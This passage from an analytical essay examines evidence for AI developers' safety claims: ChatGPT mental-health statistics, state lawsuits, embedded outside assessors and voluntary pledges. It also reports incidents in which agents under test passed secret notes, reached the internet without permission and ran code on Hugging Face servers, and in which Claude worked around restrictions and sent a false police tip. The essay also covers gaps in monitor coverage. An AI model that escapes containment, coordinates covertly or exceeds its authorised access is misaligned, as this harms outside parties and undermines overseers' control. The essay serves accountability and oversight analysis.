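If each clinician called half the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but doesn't give the share of replies rated undesirable, which is needed to calculate kappa. The newsletter Platformer notes that there is little agreement on what a chatbot should do for someone with suicidal thoughts or delusions. For instance, a hotline number seems better than nothing but is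 easy to ignore.

OpenAI also used the same guides to teach the model and to grade it. A high score therefore shows that the model learned to reply as OpenAI wanted, but not whether those replies help people. Similarly, fewer errors in a clinician's notes may not make patients healthier.

### How many people a small error rate affects

OpenAI published the 65% reduction in bad replies in real use but not the failure rate before or after the update. If 10% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning had received a bad reply each week, a 65% reduction would have lowered the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If the starting rate was 1%, it would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200. OpenAI's claim fits both cases, and even at the lower rate, thousands of these people would still get a bad reply each week.

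The 1.2 million is also uncertain, because nobody can read the conversations of 800 million people. OpenAI has to rely on automated detection, which can mistake a crime novelist or a worried friend for someone at risk. With rare events, even a tiny rate of such mistakes matters. The share of users that a detector flags is:

share flagged = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

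Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Suppose it flags 0.15% of users and catches 90% of real cases. The true number of people then depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | People who really show the signs | Share of flagged people who do |
| --- | --- | --- |
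| 0% | 1.33 million | 100% |
| 0.05% | 890,000 | 67% |
| 0.10% | 445,000 | 33% |
| 0.14% | 89,000 | 7% |

In the third row, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of the people who are not at risk, but two-thirds of its flags are still wrong. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It does not publish its false-positive rate or the share of real cases it catches, though it may have corrected its estimates for both. Detectors also undercount, because they cannot count people who never mention their plans to ChatGPT.

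Clinicians could do a basic check with little effort by reading 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations, which would let them estimate the share that were flagged correctly to within about four percentage points. Finding the cases the detector missed is much harder, because they are scattered among the conversations of hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If its estimate fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, fewer users might be in danger, or OpenAI might only have a better detector.

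### What would show cause and effect

Even a perfect count of users planning suicide would not show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less suicidal. Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. The equivalent comparison for ChatGPT requires the weekly rate of suicidal planning among similar people who don't use it, which no one has measured. Surveys usually ask about the past year, and people may answer them differently from how they write to a chatbot. Even a higher rate among users would not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since some people turn to it because they are already unwell.

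Evaluators cannot tell from chat logs what happened to a user after a conversation, because someone who stops replying after receiving a hotline number may have called it, gone to sleep or attempted suicide.

OpenAI could have learned more by giving the October update to a random half of its users a month before the others, and following up those who consented. Suppose, hypothetically, that each half contained 600,000 people at risk, and that 600 of those using the old model went to hospital for self-harm during the month. If 510 of those using the updated model did, a 15% reduction, chance would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI, unlike most companies, is large enough for such a study. Holding back a safer model for a month would be ethically awkward, although software companies routinely release updates in stages.

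An outside team would need access to some of the most private records people create, and to information about what happened to those people afterwards. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent research and drew more than 1,000 applications. This funding is useful, but it does not by itself give researchers the access they need.

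### Later updates and outside tests

OpenAI has kept adding protections. In February 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In May it described safety summaries, which carry information about risk from one conversation to the next and cover only self-harm and harm to others. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. This shows that the summaries don't spoil ordinary use, but not that they protect anyone.

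In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT that summer. After the launch, its research arm repeated the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all, for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. This before-and-after design is stronger than a single test. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. The institute also linked over a dozen new teen accounts to parents, and explicit talk of suicide or self-harm on those accounts produced no alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered one.

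According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. It may have a point about the alerts, since waiting for several signals is a standard way to reduce false alarms, and parents who get many false alarms may start ignoring them. But a teenager's first message about suicide may be the one that matters, and few parents would guess that the alerts need weeks of history.

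Common Sense Media now rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, which is worse than the "high risk" rating it gave a year earlier (Common Sense Media, 2025). The repeated prompts are better evidence than the change of label, because the group may have changed its standards. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it tests, and says it has full editorial independence.

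Newer models are not always safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found harmful replies to prompts about self-harm and suicide in 12% of cases for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. For eating disorders, the rates were 18%, 58% and 54%. Difficult prompts produce higher rates than ordinary use would, and testing a model on its own misses any protections that ChatGPT adds. Still, an improvement measured in October 2025 may not carry over to the next model.

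Other researchers use AI to play the user so they can test longer conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) simulated 90 conversations with models from OpenAI and Google. Three clinicians graded each conversation without knowing which model had replied, a precaution that OpenAI's post doesn't mention for its own graders. The simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) include a depressed person who plays down every symptom and a paranoid one who wants the chatbot to confirm that someone is watching them. Researchers can use tests like these to try every developer's model on the same difficult conversations, which they can't do with OpenAI's private tests.

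### Whether talking to ChatGPT helps

There is some evidence of benefit. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Participants in the ChatGPT group, who mostly used GPT-4o, were meant to have nine conversations about whatever was bothering them.

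On a common depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the group that received no intervention, a small to moderate effect. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT. The trial recruited people through another app owned by the therapy app's parent company, so a bias towards ChatGPT seems unlikely.

However, a second depression scale, an anxiety scale and a well-being scale showed no significant difference for ChatGPT. The researchers did not correct for testing four outcomes. The result on the first depression scale had a p-value of 0.02, and the simplest correction multiplies that by four, to 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated themselves.

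The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so it shows little about the people in OpenAI's three categories. ChatGPT could comfort thousands of mildly unhappy users and still be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality, and an average over both groups would not reveal that danger.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools trials of chatbots designed for therapy. Depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations in ten studies with 1,301 people, while eight studies with 1,161 people found no effect on anxiety. These results make it plausible that a chatbot can relieve depression, but the trials tested products other than ChatGPT.

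### What the states and families allege

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a company web page calling safety "core to our mission" and alleges that such assurances are false because OpenAI knows that ChatGPT often gives wrong or dangerous information. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely claims to test ChatGPT adequately, fails to warn of its dangers, and designs it to seem human so that people trust it and keep talking. The suit also names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

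Florida's case relies partly on private suits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with him and discouraged him from letting his family notice. Joshua Enneking's family alleges that ChatGPT insulted him and alerted no one, although it had told him it would report specific plans. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT gave the gunman information he used. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT merely provided factual information and was not responsible for the shooting.

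The complaint attributes the Raine and Enneking conversations to GPT-4o, and both families sued over events that happened before the October 2025 update. Their cases could show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were wrong, but they don't test its claim about the update.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) notes that all the allegations may predate ChatGPT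 for Teens, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same source counts dozens of private suits against the company.

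Dozens of lawsuits are not enough to establish how often ChatGPT causes harm. Among the more than a million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, some would die even if ChatGPT answered every message well. Lawyers also choose the worst cases. But a transcript, unlike a percentage, can show in detail how a safeguard failed.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

Under Florida law, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. A statement can be literally true and still meet this test, for example if it leaves out something a reasonable parent would need to know. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation can count as willful if the company should have known it was misleading people. Florida has millions of ChatGPT users, so the total penalty would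 depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

Specific claims are easier to prove deceptive than vague ones. Courts often hold that no reasonable buyer relies on vague praise, and OpenAI could argue that "core to our mission" is an example. But a court can compare a promise that parents will receive alerts with what the product does. Florida's list of allegedly false statements includes general assurances about safety and testing, but not the 65% to 80% figure. OpenAI published that figure with several caveats, which would make it harder to challenge.

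A family suing over a death generally has to prove that ChatGPT helped cause it. To win its deception claim, Florida has to prove that what OpenAI told consumers was deceptive, which it could do without establishing how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Florida's unfair practices claim is closer to the question of whether ChatGPT benefits people. It requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A court that took this test seriously would have to consider evidence like the trial by Kuta and colleagues alongside the deaths.

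These allegations are unproven. They are one side's account, and the defendants have not yet had a chance to challenge them with evidence. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". The case may also end without a finding. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A settlement like that can change a product without a ruling on whether the company deceived anyone.

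The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is at an even earlier stage. On the day the eight states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concern possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). With both marketing materials and internal safety records, investigators could compare what a company told the public with what it knew. They could also demand figures that OpenAI has not published, such as its failure rate in real conversations, although the FTC generally keeps such material confidential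 unless it brings a case.

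## OpenAI's containment failure and the outside assessors that followed

In OpenAI's best documented safety incident, in July 2026, AI models that the company was testing got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident bears on the claim that a developer can keep its own models under control while it builds more powerful ones. That claim can't be tested with crash rates or clinical trials.

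### What OpenAI had said about its controls

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out on May 28, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's safety and security practices line up with new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI releases, and covers internal use only in some cases. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on the most serious risks, which also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

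OpenAI had also let outsiders test its models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, independent groups have examined early versions before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested for deception, hacking skills and the ability to undermine oversight, among other things. Testing before release makes sense if the main danger arises once customers have the model. But a pre-release test would not have covered the model behind most of the July attack, because it was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

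### What happened between May and July

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running programs. Some of the tasks were cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in one such test. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for answers on the internet, which they were not supposed to reach, and then on other companies' servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates.

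| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices notes and internet access of this kind |
| July 4 and 5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out the shared service, and the security team opens an incident |
| July 8 | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents regain internet access |
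| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

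OpenAI's alert came eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after an agent first got online. Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then. OpenAI says it had not extended the safeguards around its public products to all its internal tests. It also had software that flags bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI was using that software on many of the largest training runs, but not on these tests.

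According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used hindsight for its investigation to make its monitoring better at catching exactly this kind of behaviour. A stronger test would be an incident that nobody had seen before.

A better monitor would not have fixed the other failure. People at OpenAI saw the warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know about the notes or understand what they meant. They cleaned up the service and let the tests restart, and the agents were back online three days later.

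### How the story grew

OpenAI's first statement described a failure in July, when an agent escaped during testing in a controlled environment in what the company called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to a Reuters story in FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). In early August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the failure's origins went back to May 7, as Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports. The late-May warning became public on August 26, when OpenAI published its full technical report.

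The reported date of the attack also changed. Fortune reported in August that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 9. According to OpenAI's later timeline, the agents were inside an application on Modal, another cloud platform, on that day and first ran code at Hugging Face on July 11. Small corrections like this are normal in an investigation, and they are a reason not to judge a developer's handling of an incident by its first statement.

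OpenAI deserves some credit for its August report, which contains unflattering facts that an outsider would have struggled to find. It had less choice about admitting the attack itself, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the models behaved as they did and published their own report the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

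### The pauses and the model that OpenAI held back

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The pause covered the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. Eight days after the announcement, the largest run was still on hold, though some smaller work had resumed.

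In a later, smaller containment failure, an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, apparently because of this incident.

In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

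In the invented example earlier, seeing a developer hold back a product raised the probability that it puts its mission first from 50% to 75%. But after July, another escape could have driven away OpenAI's customers and brought in regulators, so even a company that cared only about profit had good reason to wait. If a developer that puts its mission first had a 60% chance of holding back a model under those conditions, and one that puts profit first had a 40% chance, the probability would rise from 50% to only 60%. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

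California has also opened an investigation. OpenAI wrote its May framework partly to explain how it complies with a California law, so the state can compare the company's conduct with what it published.

### What stopping a model in 35 seconds means

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists layers of controls for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds and keeps working when other systems fail.

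Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than two and a half hours, but it is counted from when someone decides to intervene, and in July the delay was in noticing. Under a rule from August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep going for a little over half an hour even if the alert goes off immediately, or for eight days before anyone tries to stop it if no monitor is watching, as in July.

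How much model activity the monitors cover therefore matters more than how quickly the activity is stopped. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. Since August, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

### Putting the argument in writing

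Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to apply them to the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) says the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation.

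A safety case for the July tests might have been that they could not harm anyone outside OpenAI because the test environment had no route to the internet, a monitor would notice if an agent found one, and staff would stop the agent in time. All three safeguards failed in July, which would happen once in 1,000 tries if each failed 10% of the time, independently of the others.

The weak step is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. People who trust a test environment's containment may not bother to monitor what happens inside it. If containment has a 10% chance of failing, monitoring is missing in half of those failures, and staff are then too slow half the time, the chance that everything fails is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. That is 25 times the first estimate. A written case would have given someone reason to ask whether the monitor was switched on, a question with a yes or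 no answer. Outsiders can also check a written case later, but only if they have access to it.

### Anthropic's report and how to read incident counts

Anthropic has also had escapes. On October 9, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

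In one case in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A false tip is much less serious than breaking into another company's servers, but the delay suggests that Anthropic was also slow to notice what its models were doing.

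A single incident can refute a claim of containment. If a developer says that its test environments keep models off the internet, one model that gets online proves it wrong, however many others stayed inside. Counting incidents to see whether a developer is getting safer is much harder, because nobody can report an incident that nobody noticed. Suppose a developer improves both its containment and its monitoring:

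| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 10 |
| Share that monitors caught | 10% | 60% |
| Incidents reported | 2 | 6 |

Reported incidents have tripled while actual incidents have halved. A rival that monitors nothing would report zero in both years and look the safest. Evaluators also need a measure of exposure, since a company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents even if each agent is safer.

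An outsider could estimate the share of incidents the monitor misses by searching the same records independently. If the monitor flags 12 incidents and an outside reviewer finds 10, with 6 on both lists, the monitor caught 60% of the reviewer's incidents, so its 12 suggest a true total of about 20. This works only if the monitor and the reviewer miss incidents for unrelated reasons. Both will probably miss well-hidden incidents, which makes 20 too low. The estimate is still better than relying on a press release, but it requires someone from outside to read the records.

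Severity is easier to compare than frequency, because serious incidents tend to come to light even if the developer isn't monitoring for them. For example, Hugging Face would have disclosed its breach even if OpenAI had never built a monitor.

### How much an audit lets someone conclude

Outside checks of AI developers vary widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences visible. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company provides and assess the whole organisation rather than mostly a single system.

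| Level | What it lets an auditor conclude | Position in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, using more internal information and fewer of its own statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
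| AAL-3 | The same across a fuller range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Even a good audit at either of the first two levels therefore depends on some honesty from the company. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days. Their many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work from more auditing. That gives these co-authors an interest in the proposal, though it may still be right, and auditors know best what access they lack.

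In early 2026, outside assessments moved a little beyond testing single products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined each participating developer as a whole, which is one feature of AAL-2. The developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI, but METR could publish only the private facts they approved.

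The July incident strengthened the argument for going further. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it, and testing the model alone does not assess those procedures. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, had spent only three days on GPT-6 Astra before release, according to its *Scheming research* page. It was also preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI's own timeline supports the argument, since the first warning signs came from a training run in May.

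### Seven questions for assessors inside a company

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, sets out seven design questions for placing evaluators inside a developer. They concern:

- scope, meaning which risks and systems the evaluators examine
- how they gather information
- how long the assessment lasts
- when in a model's development it takes place
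- the terms of engagement between evaluator and developer
- what the evaluators may disclose
- how they escalate a concern or a dispute

GovAI recommends that assessments start now and run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. At a minimum, they should cover how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, all of which would have been relevant in July.

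Anthropic and OpenAI have since answered these questions differently. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their own assessments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

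| Assessor | Scope and access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, six staff | Employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert controls; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
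| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions on request; nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
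| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model this winter, it would have to leave it out of the public report, though the full version would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

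Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. One of the most important facts about the July incident was that a team had seen warning signs that never reached the people in charge. An assessor would most likely learn that kind of thing by talking to staff. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

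Redactions are reasonable in principle, because a report that explained how to get out of OpenAI's test environments would help attackers. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers then have to trust Apollo's conclusion without it. Transluce and Apollo can both explain how redactions affected their work. This is useful because a reader who knows that the evidence on monitoring is missing will know not to treat the report as evidence that monitoring works.

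OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers usually give companies such time, but a warning may then arrive after the company has moved on to a newer model. OpenAI shelved one version of Astra and released the next within about two months, so a report delayed that long could be out of date when it appears.

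Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still has reason to want to be invited back, because it intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI also decides on Transluce's requests for access and approves its embedded staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI. Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off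 periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom, at least on paper. But comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its independence, because examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. METR is also assessing both companies, which helps it compare them but shows how few organisations can do this work.

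### Altman's pledge and the November pilot

Mowshowitz recounts that Sam Altman promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators the same access as OpenAI's own staff, after Anthropic made a similar promise. The pilot OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower than that promise. Transluce, a participant, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what the company promised, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The incident shows why they are concerned. An employee can follow an odd result from one team's records to another's, but an assessor who must ask OpenAI for each new kind of access can investigate only what OpenAI agrees to show, and tends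 to ask about problems that someone already suspects.

The difference affects how much readers can infer from a clean report. Suppose that 2% of a developer's runs contain serious misbehaviour. An assessor who picks 50 runs at random and recognises misbehaviour on sight has a 36% chance of finding nothing (0.98⁵⁰), so a clean report is weak evidence, but readers can interpret it. If the developer picks the 50, the chance depends on how the developer chose, so nobody can calculate it. METR's assessment avoids some of this problem because METR can set its own priorities, but only within the largest training run.

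OpenAI replies that assessors get what each evaluation needs, including source code, training data and conversations with researchers, in a secure environment on its premises, and that this is a first phase. Starting small is defensible on security grounds, because a company that has just failed to contain its own models has good reason to be careful about who can reach them. The six weeks with Transluce should also show which kinds of access are useful. Altman said on the day of the announcement that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".

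So far, OpenAI has kept part of the pledge Altman made in September. The company says the pilot meets its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which was stronger. He is glad the pilot exists and hopes it will lead to the full version.

The sequence is also a small test of Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. OpenAI followed Anthropic's pledge with one of its own, which supports the idea. But OpenAI's pledge was weaker, and after the events of July the company had its own reasons to invite outside assessors.

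Announcing an assessment is an output, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. Transluce has promised to publish a list of the access requests OpenAI approved and declined. The list will be useful even if the report finds nothing wrong, because it will show what Transluce could not examine.

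## Voluntary safety pledges and how companies were scored on them

Altman's pledge on outside evaluators is one of many safety promises that AI developers have made since 2023. Outsiders can check promises more directly than any other part of a mission claim, and two large scoring exercises have tried to do so across many companies. Both were limited because the companies control most of the evidence.

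### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to publish what the models can and can't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

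*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise; leaks and press reports did not count.

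The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 4 points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest areas were protecting model weights, with an average of 22.9%, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with 34.4%. The study's abstract gives 17% for model weights because the text lists the software company Palantir at 0%, while the score table lists it at 100%. This discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one point.

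### One indicator from pledge to score

The companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. For the indicator on governments, Wang and colleagues required that:

- the information was not already public
- the company shared it through a lasting arrangement, on its own initiative
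- the main purpose was safety
- the information concerned one of the subjects in the pledge

They then looked for evidence from each company. Stability AI had taken part in a US Senate forum on AI, but it scored 0 because it had not initiated the contact and the contact was not ongoing. Scale AI sold services to the federal government, but this did not show that it shared safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 1 because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. The result was 2 passes out of 16, or 12.5%.

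These conditions are sensible, but they are stricter than the promise. A company that had spent a year negotiating an agreement could fairly say it had "worked toward" sharing information, but it would score 0. The researchers had little choice but to set their own conditions, because the commitments don't define what counts as keeping them.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team then discussed and settled each disagreement. About half of the final scores were 1s, so the two researchers would have agreed about half the time by chance, which makes kappa (agreement corrected for chance) roughly 0.5.

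### What the scores leave open

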